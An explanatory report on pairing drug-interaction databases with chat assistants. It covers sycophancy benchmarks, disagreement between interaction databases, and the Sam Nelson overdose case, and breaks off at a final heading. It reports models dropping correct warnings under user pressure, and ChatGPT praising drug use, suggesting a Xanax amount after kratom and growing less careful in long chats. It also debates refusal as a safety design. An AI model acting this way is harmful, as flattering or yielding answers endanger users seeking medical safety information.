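Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models, some much larger, on 600 scripted conversations in which the user holds a false medical belief. The models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of their first replies and 75.7% of their fifth replies. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but it agreed at least once in half of its conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 95%. The scoring was stricter than TABIB's, since a reply that included warnings still counted as unsafe if it supported the belief. Only a third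 of the conversations concerned medication, and few of those were about combinations.

Temperature again made little difference. When Joy and Farhan reran four of the models at a temperature of 0.7, the average turn at which the models first gave in changed by about a fifth of a turn. Telling the models not to give in to the user helped more, but they still gave unsafe agreement in 44% of replies, down from 58%.

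Each objection a user makes becomes part of the model's input for its next reply, and training pushes the model towards replies that please users. *When helpfulness backfires* describes how overemphasizing helpfulness can lead a model to go along with a request that contradicts its medical knowledge.

The newest large models may be much harder to sway. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that one kind of misleading follow-up cut Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on medical exam questions from 91.2% to 13.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 92.5% to 47.8%. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the right answer in nearly every exchange when a user contradicted them, and their worst result was 8 out of 10.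 But that comparison used only ten patient records, and the questions were about facts written in the record, not drug interactions. It also stopped after five rounds of pressure, far fewer than in real cases such as the conversations of Sam Nelson, a young man who died of an overdose after months of asking ChatGPT about drugs.

In the same comparison, the unmodified 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had the correct answer in its context but abandoned it in all ten cases by the third push. A small model could abandon a checker's correct warning in the same way, even if the lookup were required. A binding gate would prevent this if it applied to every reply, not just the first.

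Changing the model is another option. Tripathi and colleagues adjusted MedGemma's internal activations whenever a detector flagged pressure from the user or a false claim. Across 600 sequences of escalating pressure, the adjusted model gave way later than the original in 551 and sooner in 12.

A model should sometimes change its answer, though. A user who objects that the drug is a cream, or that the dose is very low, may be giving information that changes the risk. A gate that ignores every objection would miss this information.

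### Repeating the same mistake

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In Huang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT was among the most repeatable of the five assistants, with a correlation of 0.94, but it found only 45% of the prescription problems and 10 of the 33 drug interactions. The version tested was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Kimi was about as repeatable and found 70% of the problems. On another benchmark, DoseBench, repeatability exceeded accuracy in every model.

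MedGemma was an extreme example in another part of TABIB, which asked whether an interaction existed for 200 contraindicated pairs and 68 harmless ones. The model answered "no" 99% of the time and was right for 26% of the pairs, both at temperature zero and at its recommended setting. A user could ask it about a dangerous pair repeatedly and almost always be wrongly told that there is no interaction.

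### What is determinism worth?

Determinism makes a system much easier to audit. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model, running with ordinary random sampling, reliably warns about one dangerous pair. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. The number of tests also grows with the number of drug names. French medicines average 4.3 brand names per substance, according to Touchent and de la Clergerie, so with the generic names included, a typical pair can be named in about 28 ways (5.3 × 5.3). Testing each one 300 times would take about 8,400 questions, all in a single phrasing and without any clinical notes or objections.

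To test a drug pair in a checker, the tester reads one record and confirms that about 11 names lead to it. Those name checks don't have to be repeated for other pairs that include either drug. A company could reduce the testing a model needs by running it on software that always gives the same answer to identical text, but the tester would still have to try the different names and phrasings.

Errors in a checker are also easier to fix, because one correction to a record covers every name that leads to it. A company can retrain a model or add an instruction, but it has to test whether the correction works for the drug's other names. The RABBITS results suggest that it may not, since models that could match a drug's names to each other still lost accuracy when the names changed.

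The third benefit is that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If a company logs the drug codes and the database version, it can reproduce the checker's result months later, even if editors have since revised the database. This is harder with a hosted model because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, providers may replace a model without changing its name, although OpenAI gives developers an identifier that helps them notice.

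A newer version of a model can also do worse on a particular topic. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* includes 24 short questions about drug interactions, on which GPT-5 scored 58%, GPT-5.1 29% and GPT-5.2 38%. The set is small and contains only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, so the scores are not general error rates. GPT-5.2 had the best overall score on the full benchmark, so a company that checked only that score would not notice that it did worse than GPT-5 on interactions.

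Determinism does not reduce the average number of errors. If a model misses each dangerous pair 10% of the time and a checker's table lacks 10% of dangerous pairs, the two have the same error rate averaged over all dangerous pairs. When 1,000 people ask about the same dangerous pair, the model falsely reassures about 100 of them, while the checker falsely reassures either nobody or all 1,000, depending on whether the pair is in its table. The checker's errors are easier to find and correct once someone reports them. Until then, asking the checker again won't help, whereas asking the model again might produce the warning.

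In a chat assistant, the checker's consistency also depends on the language model, which usually has to pick out the substances from the user's message and, if the lookup is optional, decide whether to run the checker. Both steps can vary with the wording, the drug names and the surrounding text, just as the model's own answers do. In Normand and colleagues' study, the model mistook the heart drug Monomil XL for clopidogrel. A lookup based on that reading would have returned the record for the wrong drug, however complete the checker's table was.

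## How complete are the rule-based checkers, and do they agree with one another?

The main commercial databases contain nearly all of the few interactions that experts consider most urgent. For other drug pairs, the databases disagree about which ones interact and how serious the interactions are. Pharmacy and hospital software often fails to show warnings that its database contains. A company that routes questions through a checker must choose a database and a cut-off for warnings, and both choices affect how many dangerous combinations it misses and how many harmless ones it warns about.

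### Do checkers catch well-known interactions?

In 2008 and 2009, researchers visited 64 pharmacies in Arizona and entered 18 prescriptions for an invented patient into each pharmacy's computer. They looked at 19 pairs of those drugs, 13 with a clinically important interaction and six without. The median pharmacy's software caught about 11 of the 13 interacting pairs (85%), and the worst caught three. No pharmacy's software flagged more than one of the other six. Only 18 of the 64 pharmacies got every pair right.

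Larger and more recent tests come from US hospitals. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* by Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) describes a simulation run by the Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety ratings of hospitals. A clinician enters orders for made-up patients into the hospital's live ordering system and records whether it gives a warning. Experts took almost all of the dangerous orders from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes safe orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems warn about too many of them.

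Across all types of prescribing error, the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Interactions were among the easier categories. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports an average interaction score of 77.5% for 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018, so the systems gave no warning for more than one in five of the dangerous pairs.

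Many of these misses probably come from hospitals' settings rather than gaps in the databases. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, ran the Leapfrog test on Wolters Kluwer's Medi-Span database with every alert switched on. Medi-Span flagged all the dangerous pairs. Hospitals that used it flagged an average of 78.0% in 2018 and 72.3% in 2019, and individual hospitals ranged from 0% to 100% in 2018.

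Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, and the score counts only unsafe orders, so a product with every alert on has an advantage. But the result suggests that the missing warnings were in the database. Hospitals can set the minimum severity and strength of evidence for an alert, and some have downgraded interactions from severe to moderate so that clinicians see fewer alerts. The brand of records software explained only about 0.1% of the variation in overall scores.

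Leapfrog now combines interactions with duplicate prescriptions in one category, so the 2019 figure appears to be the latest for interactions alone. Hospitals still differ widely. Co and colleagues cite 2024 results from one health system whose 16 hospitals used the same records software and the same database but had overall scores from 26% to 89%. The current Leapfrog standard requires a hospital's system to catch only 60% of common, serious prescribing errors (Leapfrog Group, 2026).

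A chat company would have to choose settings like these, so two assistants that use the same database could give different warnings. A regulator who wanted to know which warnings users receive would have to test the assistant itself.

### How much do the databases overlap?

*Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the full contents of the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines regulator's Thesaurus, and Micromedex. Of the 121,351 interacting drug pairs listed in at least one source, only 5.7% appeared in all three and 78% appeared in just one, partly because Micromedex covers about twice as many drugs as either of the others. But even among drugs that all three cover, 56% of the pairs appeared in only one source and 16% in all three.

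Databases from a single country overlap just as little. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, examined First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum, which US hospitals and pharmacies use. They found 79% of drug pairs in only one database and 5% in all three. When the databases listed the same pair, though, they tended to agree on its severity, especially for contraindicated combinations.

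Whole-database counts include many pairs that almost nobody takes. Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, instead checked the medication lists of 627 patients in Germany, who took about five drugs each on average. They used Stockley's (a subscription service for professionals), the free website Drugs.com and the Swiss service MediQ. Together, the three checkers found 1,684 different interactions. All three listed 19% of these and gave the same severity grade to only 3.3%.

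The databases differed most on what counts as severe. Stockley's put 264 pairs in its top category, Drugs.com 133 and MediQ 10. Of the 336 pairs that were severe in at least one database, six were severe in all three. These are some of the disagreements about drugs that patients in the study were taking:

| Pair | Stockley's | Drugs.com | MediQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | Mild | Severe | Moderate |
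| Paracetamol and ibuprofen | Severe | Not listed | Mild |
| Aspirin and enoxaparin (a blood thinner) | Moderate | Severe | Moderate |
| Ibuprofen and methylprednisolone (a steroid) | Severe | Moderate | Not listed |
| Citalopram (an antidepressant) and fingolimod (for multiple sclerosis) | Severe | Severe | Moderate |

Many people take paracetamol and ibuprofen together for pain or fever. A binding gate that blocked every pair in Stockley's top category would make the assistant advise against this combination, while one that used Drugs.com would flag no interaction.

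Checkers also often disagree about antidotes. Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues checked 38 antidotes against 50 common medicines in Micromedex and WebMD (*Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes*). Micromedex listed 100 interactions and WebMD 118, but only 64 were in both. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was −0.126. The negative value overstates the disagreement, because the calculation appears to leave out more than 1,700 pairs that neither database listed.

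In one disagreement, Micromedex lists flumazenil with alprazolam as contraindicated, and WebMD does not list the pair. Flumazenil is the antidote for an overdose of benzodiazepines such as alprazolam, so in an emergency the interaction may be the purpose of the treatment. WebMD lists protamine, another antidote, as having a serious interaction with clopidogrel, and Micromedex has no entry for that pair. Chat users will rarely ask about antidotes, which clinicians mostly give in emergencies.

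Sharma (2025) used more ordinary drugs, 150 pairs of heart and diabetes medicines. The pairs were chosen because standard references described a clinically relevant interaction for each, and a panel of five experts approved the selection. Lexicomp nevertheless recorded an interaction for only 105 pairs, compared with 117 for Drugs.com and 122 for DrugBank, a database that many researchers use. Either Lexicomp lacks interactions that matter or the other sources include some that don't, and comparing the databases can't show which.

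### What this does to the models' test scores

The choice of database as the answer key can change a model's score considerably. *Evaluating the Sensitivity, Specificity, and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing AI* (2023) scored the same chatbot answers on 255 drug pairs against two databases. Micromedex listed 47 clinically relevant interactions among the pairs, and Drugs.com listed 79. Bing AI was 79% accurate against Micromedex and 89% against Drugs.com. Some of that gap may be because Bing AI could search the web and often cited Drugs.com.

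The same problem affects TABIB, which takes its correct grades from the French regulator's list. In *Does DDI-Predictor Help Pharmacists to Detect Drug-Drug Interactions and Resolve Medication Issues*, that list detected 40.0% of the interactions found in routine hospital practice. A table of metabolic pathways from Geneva University Hospital detected 76.5%, and DDI-Predictor, which estimates how much one drug changes exposure to another, detected 85.2%. Both tools deal with drug metabolism, so the comparison may have favoured them. Still, some pairs that a benchmark treats as harmless may be missing from its source. For example, niacin with statins can damage muscle, and the BNF grades the combination as severe, but the 2019 edition of the French list had no entry for it. A model tested against that edition would have lost marks for a correct warning.

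### Why editors grade the same pair differently

Kontsioti and colleagues give the example of the antidepressant paroxetine and the opioid painkiller tramadol. The BNF rated the pair "severe" and Micromedex rated it "major", but the 2019 French Thesaurus gave it the lowest of its four grades, "take into consideration". Paroxetine blocks CYP2D6, an enzyme that converts tramadol into an active form, so the patient may get less pain relief. The combination also increases the risk of serotonin syndrome. An editor mainly concerned about pain relief might therefore choose a lower grade than one mainly concerned about serotonin syndrome.

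The scales also measure different things. In the BNF, "severe" means that the result may be life-threatening or cause permanent harm, and the definition does not include likelihood. The French grades are instructions to prescribers, ranging from "contraindicated" to "take into consideration", so editors can allow for a low probability. A rare but potentially fatal reaction could get a high grade on the BNF's scale and a low one on the French scale even if both teams read the evidence the same way.

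The evidence behind the checkers' entries is often limited. Controlled studies clearly establish only 9% of the interactions in Micromedex. For another 71%, the documentation strongly suggests an interaction, but good controlled studies are lacking. Better-known interactions have more support, though it is sometimes still limited. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) found that Lexidrug rated the evidence as high for 23.5% of 280 frequent and clinically important pairs. Where studies are lacking, editors have to decide whether a few case reports justify an entry, or whether a drug probably behaves like others in its class. Drugs in the same class can differ, and statins, for example, do not all interact in the same way.

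Later studies sometimes contradict a warning. Stockley's and Drugs.com both rate citalopram with fingolimod as severe because of a possible effect on heart rhythm. Hecker and colleagues cite clinical studies in which abnormal heart tracings were no more common in patients who took fingolimod with an antidepressant of this type than in patients who took fingolimod alone. Pharmacy Times' *Customization of Drug Interaction Software* (2011) mentions alerts for atorvastatin with clopidogrel, although research had shown that the two drugs do not interact.

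Fear of lawsuits may also lead commercial publishers to list too many interactions, as Kontsioti and colleagues suggest. A company could be sued for leaving out a real interaction, but probably not for including an unnecessary one. Their results fit this explanation. Of the 6,970 pairs that all three sources list, 82% are in the top two grades in Micromedex, the commercial database, while 43% are rated severe in the BNF. But fear of liability can't be the whole explanation, because commercial databases also differ greatly from one another. In Fung and colleagues' simulation, Micromedex would have produced almost six times as many alerts as First DataBank.

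A database's intended audience also doesn't reliably predict how cautious it will be. Yaowaluk and colleagues think WebMD lists more interactions than Micromedex because WebMD is for the public, who should be fully informed. Hecker and colleagues suggest that Drugs.com lists fewer than MediQ because mild interactions would confuse patients. Yet *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* reports that Drugs.com lists about 1.5 times as many interactions as Micromedex, which is for professionals. The extra entries include pioglitazone with metformin, which doctors routinely prescribe together for diabetes.

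### What a table of drug pairs leaves out

Some disagreements arise because the right answer depends on more than the names of the two drugs. Dose may explain the three different grades for amlodipine and simvastatin, since the US label allows the combination only at lower doses of simvastatin.

How a drug is given also matters. Stockley's rated timolol with latanoprost as severe, and neither of the other databases listed the pair. Manufacturers sell the two drugs combined in one eye drop for glaucoma. Timolol also comes as a tablet for high blood pressure, and a warning that makes sense for the tablet may not make sense for the drops.

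Some drug pairs come with timing advice, such as taking the two drugs several hours apart, or stopping one and waiting before starting the other. A lookup can return that advice, but someone still has to find out when the user took the last dose. Kontsioti and colleagues also found little agreement between any two databases they compared about which pairs need a waiting period.

Poor kidney function can let a drug build up, and inherited differences in enzymes such as CYP2D6 change how quickly people break down many antidepressants. MediQ includes some genetic information, but most people who ask a chat assistant about two drugs will not have had a genetic test, so the assistant could at most warn them that the answer may vary.

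A table of drug pairs returns a separate warning for each pair, but it has no entry for the risk of taking several drugs at once. One woman in the German study took citalopram, ondansetron, solifenacin and mitoxantrone, and Stockley's rated all six possible pairs as severe. At least three of these drugs can prolong the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. A pairwise table could also miss a risk that builds up from several pairs if each one falls below the cut-off.

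New drugs have fewer entries because researchers have had less time to study them and doctors less time to report problems. Hecker and colleagues found more information on interferon beta, which doctors have prescribed for decades, than on newer drugs such as cladribine. A new drug may therefore have a short list of interactions only because it is new.

### When the checker finds nothing

Two drugs may interact even if a database records no interaction between them, because its editors may not have assessed the pair. MediQ shows whether its editors know of no interaction or have not yet assessed the pair. Hecker and colleagues merged these two answers to simplify their analysis. A chat assistant that did the same could give false reassurance about pairs that nobody had checked.

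Some of the gaps involve drugs that people might well ask about. When Kontsioti and colleagues collected their data in 2018, Micromedex had no entry for the antifungal voriconazole with tadalafil, the erectile dysfunction drug sold as Cialis. Voriconazole blocks the enzyme CYP3A4, which raises tadalafil levels in the body. The BNF did not list flecainide with propafenone, both of which treat abnormal heart rhythms. Editors may have added these entries since.

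A lookup can also come back empty because the database doesn't include one of the drugs. Hecker and colleagues could not find the antihistamine dimetindene or the asthma drug fenoterol in Drugs.com. In Sharma's comparison, Drugs.com had no entry for nine of the 150 pairs and reported no interaction for another 24. The cut-off can also produce an empty result, because an assistant that shows only severe interactions will leave out moderate ones that the database contains.

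The software can pass these reasons on to the model or the user only if the publisher supplies them and the company keeps them separate. A user who saw "Our database has not assessed this combination" would at least know to ask a pharmacist.

### The case for the databases

Most of the pairs the databases disagree about are not the most dangerous ones, so the low overlap makes the databases look worse than they are. Fung and colleagues also tested them against a short list from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US government agency, of interactions that experts consider important enough to warn clinicians about in any setting. When they applied the list to a set of real prescriptions, each of the three commercial databases covered 99.8% to 99.9% of the resulting alerts. This figure counts alerts rather than drug pairs, so a database could miss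 a rarely prescribed pair with little effect on its result.

Coverage is lower on a longer list. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) reports that the commercial database Multum contained 328 of the 360 critical interactions in a reference set (91%). Two public sources, DrugBank and the US government's NDF-RT, each contained only about 60%. DrugBank has changed since then, and it listed more of Sharma's pairs than Lexicomp did. But it gave advice on managing the interaction for only three of the 122 pairs it flagged, so an assistant that relied on it would often have to get that advice from the model.

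Short lists reduce disagreement by including only the interactions that a panel of experts can agree on. The ONC also has a list of interactions that do not justify interrupting a clinician. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* uses the high-priority list as its source of interaction data to avoid large numbers of entries that were unimportant or had little evidence behind them. The drawback for a chat assistant is that most pairs a user could name are on neither list.

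Defenders can also point out that editors fix mistakes once they find them. In 2020 the French regulator raised its rating of paroxetine with tramadol by two grades, to "not recommended". Medi-Span scored only 50% on the part of the Leapfrog test that covers drugs given by the wrong route, and Co and colleagues report that the publisher is adding the missing scenarios. MediQ lets users request an assessment of a pair it doesn't cover. Errors are easier to find in some products than in others. Lexicomp shows its references, a reliability rating and the date of the last update, while Medscape's free checker shows none of these, according to *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software*.

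### Choosing a database means choosing a trade-off

In Fung and colleagues' simulation, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. Since all three cover almost everything on the ONC list, nearly all of the 120 alerts that Micromedex adds over First DataBank must concern interactions that aren't on the list. Some of those alerts may prevent harm and others will be false alarms, but we can't tell from the list how many are of each kind.

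A binding gate that acted only on interactions MediQ rates as severe would affect 11 of the 627 German patients (2%). If it acted on a severe rating from any of the three databases, it would affect 221 (35%). Hecker and colleagues advise clinicians to consult more than one database to miss fewer interactions. A company could build this into its assistant, but the assistant would then also repeat the false alarms of every database it used. A gate that required all three databases to agree would apply to only six drug pairs, all involving citalopram.

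The best choice of database also depends on the model. A broad database suits a model that misses interactions, as DeepSeek-Chat did, but it would confirm many of the false alarms from a model that warns too often, such as ChatGPT-5.

A company can't use these comparisons to pick the most accurate database, because they measure how often the databases agree, not whether patients were harmed. Hecker and colleagues did not record whether any of the 221 patients with a severe rating had a bad reaction, so we don't know whether MediQ's ratings were too low or the other two databases' ratings were too high.

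## Can a checker answer questions about alcohol, supplements and illegal drugs?

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student from California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, kratom and Xanax. Kratom is a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and Xanax is a brand of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine. All three depress the central nervous system and can slow breathing. Hours before he died, Nelson asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would ease the nausea he felt after taking kratom.

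His parents are suing OpenAI. Publishers built interaction databases mainly for prescription medicines, so a question like his is hard for a checker to answer. Better data may not be enough, because ChatGPT did warn him.

### What the chat logs contain

Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to the news site SFGATE. According to its article *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), he first asked about kratom in November 2023, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to give any information and told him to see a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he wrote, and closed the page.

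Over the next 18 months ChatGPT became much more likely to answer. In February 2025 he asked whether he could combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and it told him this was unsafe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it advised him on how to do it. In other conversations it suggested music to go with a drug and praised his plan to take more cough syrup next time.

On 17 May 2025 a friend used Nelson's account to report that he had taken an enormous overdose of Xanax. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Its replies became less careful as the questions continued for ten hours. It kept warning that he was taking dangerous amounts, but also told him that Xanax could reduce nausea caused by kratom.

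Later in that conversation, Nelson seemed to have taken both drugs. He asked whether they could blur his vision and added that he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but told him what he felt was normal and would probably wear off. He survived, but Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurred vision could have been a sign that Nelson's nervous system was beginning to shut down.

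Two weeks later, shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT he had taken kratom and asked about Xanax. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. It also said Xanax could calm his body and suggested an amount to take if his symptoms felt intense. It offered further help if the nausea lasted, for example with Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness.

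The toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably depressed his nervous system until he stopped breathing. His blood alcohol was well above the US limit for driving. He had begun the conversation by asking about 7-OH, a much stronger drug related to kratom, so he may have taken that too. It is unclear how much Xanax he took, or whether he drank before or after he read ChatGPT's reply.

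### What his parents allege

Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax and kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). News outlets describe the complaint in somewhat different ways, as Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* and an article by Gizmodo illustrate. The strongest version comes from a press release by one of the groups representing the parents, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. The logs support some of these allegations better than others:

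| Allegation | What SFGATE found in the logs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT suggested Xanax unprompted (Engadget) | Nelson asked that night whether small amounts of Xanax would help. ChatGPT then suggested a specific amount. |
| ChatGPT advised him that the combination was safe (CBS News) | ChatGPT called it dangerous, then described when he could take Xanax anyway. |
| ChatGPT gave no basic warning that the mix could be fatal (Tech Justice Law) | ChatGPT warned of danger and ruled out Xanax after alcohol. The published passages from that night do not mention death. |
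| ChatGPT never advised him to seek urgent medical help (Gizmodo) | The published reply from that night recommends home remedies. ChatGPT had urged emergency help two weeks earlier. |

The complaint appears to be more careful than the press release. Gizmodo reports that it acknowledges a warning about mixing benzodiazepines with other sedatives or opioids. According to PPC Land's account, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT did not recommend medical attention as Nelson got worse and had blurred vision and hiccups, which can indicate shallow breathing.

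Before the parents sued, OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation" in a statement to SFGATE. It said its models are designed to give factual information, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage people to seek support from others. It declined to answer detailed questions on the record.

NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Turner-Scott raised with the US Congress the question of who is responsible. No court appears to have ruled on her allegations. Other families' suits against OpenAI were still pending in a San Francisco court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

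### What would a checker have returned?

If Nelson's question had gone to a checker, it would have had to look up kratom with alprazolam. Lexidrug and Drugs.com both appear to have entries for kratom, and a database that lists an interaction between kratom and benzodiazepines such as alprazolam would warn that each drug adds to the other's sedation. Databases might grade the severity differently, as they do for ordinary medicines. A checker with no entry for kratom would return nothing, and an assistant could then wrongly reassure the user.

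The warning about alcohol with alprazolam is much better established, but the checker would have given it only if the assistant had been told that Nelson was drinking. In the published passages from that night, ChatGPT told him not to combine Xanax with alcohol but did not ask whether he had drunk any. If it had asked and he had answered truthfully, the lookup would have covered three pairs instead of one.

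A checker's coverage of a substance depends more on medical use than on legal status. An illegal drug may have a product label and clinical trials if doctors also use it. Kratom is legal in much of the United States, but the FDA has not approved any medicine made from it, so the checker's editors have no label to start from.

| Substance | Evidence that editors can use | What a lookup by name leaves out |
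|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Warnings on the labels of opioids, benzodiazepines and many other medicines | How much the person drank, and when |
| St John's wort | Studies in volunteers, and warnings on prescription labels | Differences between products |
| Cannabis | Labels for prescription cannabinoids such as dronabinol | Strength, and whether the person smoked or ate it |
| Kratom | Its effects on the body, and case reports | Whether the product is plain leaf or concentrated 7-OH |
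| Cocaine and ketamine | Labels for their use as anaesthetics | What the seller mixed in |
| MDMA (ecstasy) and LSD | Mostly case reports and small trials | Whether the product contains the drug at all |

Even a good entry may not suit the person asking. Ketamine advice written for anaesthetists applies to a known dose and a monitored patient. Someone who bought the drug from a dealer doesn't know the dose, isn't being monitored, and may not have ketamine at all. Counterfeit Xanax (alprazolam) tablets sometimes contain fentanyl, a very strong opioid, in which case a checker that looked up alprazolam would be checking the wrong drug.

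Name mapping is harder too. Street names change quickly and vary by place, and one name can refer to several substances. A program might reasonably map 7-OH to the kratom entry because the compound is found in kratom, but if that entry describes the plant, the user would get advice about a much weaker product.

### Charts made for people who use drugs

Harm-reduction groups have built their own tables to fill some of these gaps. Harm reduction means trying to limit the damage from drug use without requiring people to stop first. The best-known table comes from TripSit, a volunteer organisation that also runs an online chat for people who have taken drugs and want someone to talk to.

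TripSit's chart is a grid of about two dozen recreational drugs, drug classes and common medicines. Each cell gives a fixed answer for a pair, so a chat assistant could query it in the same way as a commercial checker. The chart has six grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Low risk and synergy | The drugs strengthen each other's effects, with little added danger expected |
| Low risk and no synergy | Little change is expected |
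| Low risk and decrease | One drug weakens the other |
| Caution | Usually not physically harmful, but the effects may be unpleasant or hard to predict |
| Unsafe | A considerable risk of physical harm |
| Dangerous | A risk extreme enough that people should always avoid the pair |

The chart rates benzodiazepines as "dangerous" with either alcohol or opioids. Because it groups many drugs by class, a program that used it for Nelson's question would have needed a rule for kratom. If the program treated kratom as an opioid, it would have returned the most serious grade. Classifying kratom this way is cautious but debatable, since it can act more like a stimulant in small amounts.

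Researchers have never tested many of the combinations in trials, so the volunteers draw on reports from people who have taken them as well as on published research. These reports are weak evidence of safety, because people who died can't write one and those who do write often don't know exactly what they took. No published study appears to compare the chart's grades with hospital or poison-centre records, so nobody knows its sensitivity or specificity.

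The low-risk grades would be the hardest for a chat company to use. They separate drugs that strengthen each other's effects from drugs that don't, and some readers will want that information to get a stronger effect. An assistant that repeated "low risk and synergy" could seem to recommend the combination. A company could avoid this by using only the "unsafe" and "dangerous" grades and treating every other result as unknown. It would then give less information than TripSit does, but it wouldn't reassure anyone based on evidence that can't justify it.

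### Refuse or answer?

Harm-reduction workers argue that refusing to answer a question about drugs does not stop people from taking them. Someone who gets no answer can ask friends or strangers on a forum, who may know less. Nelson's first conversation fits this argument, because he said he was trying to avoid an overdose and got no safety information. It doesn't show that an answer would have helped him, though, and he later got many answers from the same chatbot.

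Supporters also point to studies of other services, namely syringe exchanges and programmes that hand out naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. These studies have generally found fewer deaths or infections without an increase in drug use. US laws that widened access to naloxone are associated with a 9–11% fall in opioid deaths.

How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. No published study has measured how often the leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go after a refusal, or whether people who are refused come to more harm than people who get an answer. Syringe exchanges also don't praise visitors for planning their next session well. The research gives some support for telling people about risks, but none for the encouragement in Nelson's logs.

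Clinicians worry instead that a chatbot can't examine the person. Smolin told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom, and that AI does not ask the follow-up questions that safe advice requires. But when SFGATE showed him Nelson's request to leave out the dangers, he said that he could not answer without discussing them, and that Nelson was right to worry. A harm-reduction worker could give the same reply. Clinicians and harm-reduction workers disagree less about warnings than about what should follow a warning when the person intends to take the combination anyway.

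Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks health products should use only vetted information and should not answer when they lack it. He thinks general-purpose chatbots will never be safe on these topics because their training data includes so much false material from the internet. A binding gate would partly do what he wants. But a gate that refused whenever the table had no entry would refuse most often for new street drugs, for which reliable information is hardest to find elsewhere.

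OpenAI's stated approach is for the model to give facts, decline harmful requests and point people towards help. Its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for illicit activities or for tailored medical advice. OpenAI has reason to avoid a blanket refusal, since a question about Xanax and alcohol might come from a patient with a prescription. The weakness is that the model has to decide in each conversation what counts as harmful, and OpenAI has acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

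On the evidence so far, the most defensible policy is to answer questions about danger and refuse requests for amounts or for ways to strengthen the effect. A checker could help answer the questions about danger, because its "avoid combination" verdict is clear and contains no instructions for taking the drugs.

### When the person has already taken the drugs

A warning about a combination is most useful before someone takes it. On 31 May Nelson had taken kratom and was asking about Xanax, so a firm "no" might still have changed what he did. On 17 May he seemed to have taken both by the time he asked about his vision, so a checker's warning to avoid the combination would have come too late to prevent it.

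At that point he needed emergency advice. Someone who is breathing slowly, has blue lips or is hard to wake needs an ambulance, whatever the database lists for the pair. Naloxone may help if an opioid is involved, but it does not reverse the effects of alcohol or benzodiazepines. An interaction monograph for clinicians may list the symptoms of an overdose, but the assistant still has to recognize that the user is describing them.

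A company would therefore need a second rule that does not depend on the lookup. If a user says they have taken depressant drugs and reports a symptom such as blurred vision, the assistant should ask whether they are having trouble breathing or staying awake and tell them how to get urgent help. It should do this even if the user has asked it not to mention the dangers. The rule would send some people to a poison centre or hospital unnecessarily, but for this group a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm.

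An intoxicated person may also be unable to follow a long answer, or may fall asleep before finishing it. A short instruction to call for help and stay with another person would help them more than a correct page about the mechanism. It would still only help if the user acted on it, and Nelson was alone in his bedroom.

### Which failure would a lookup have fixed?

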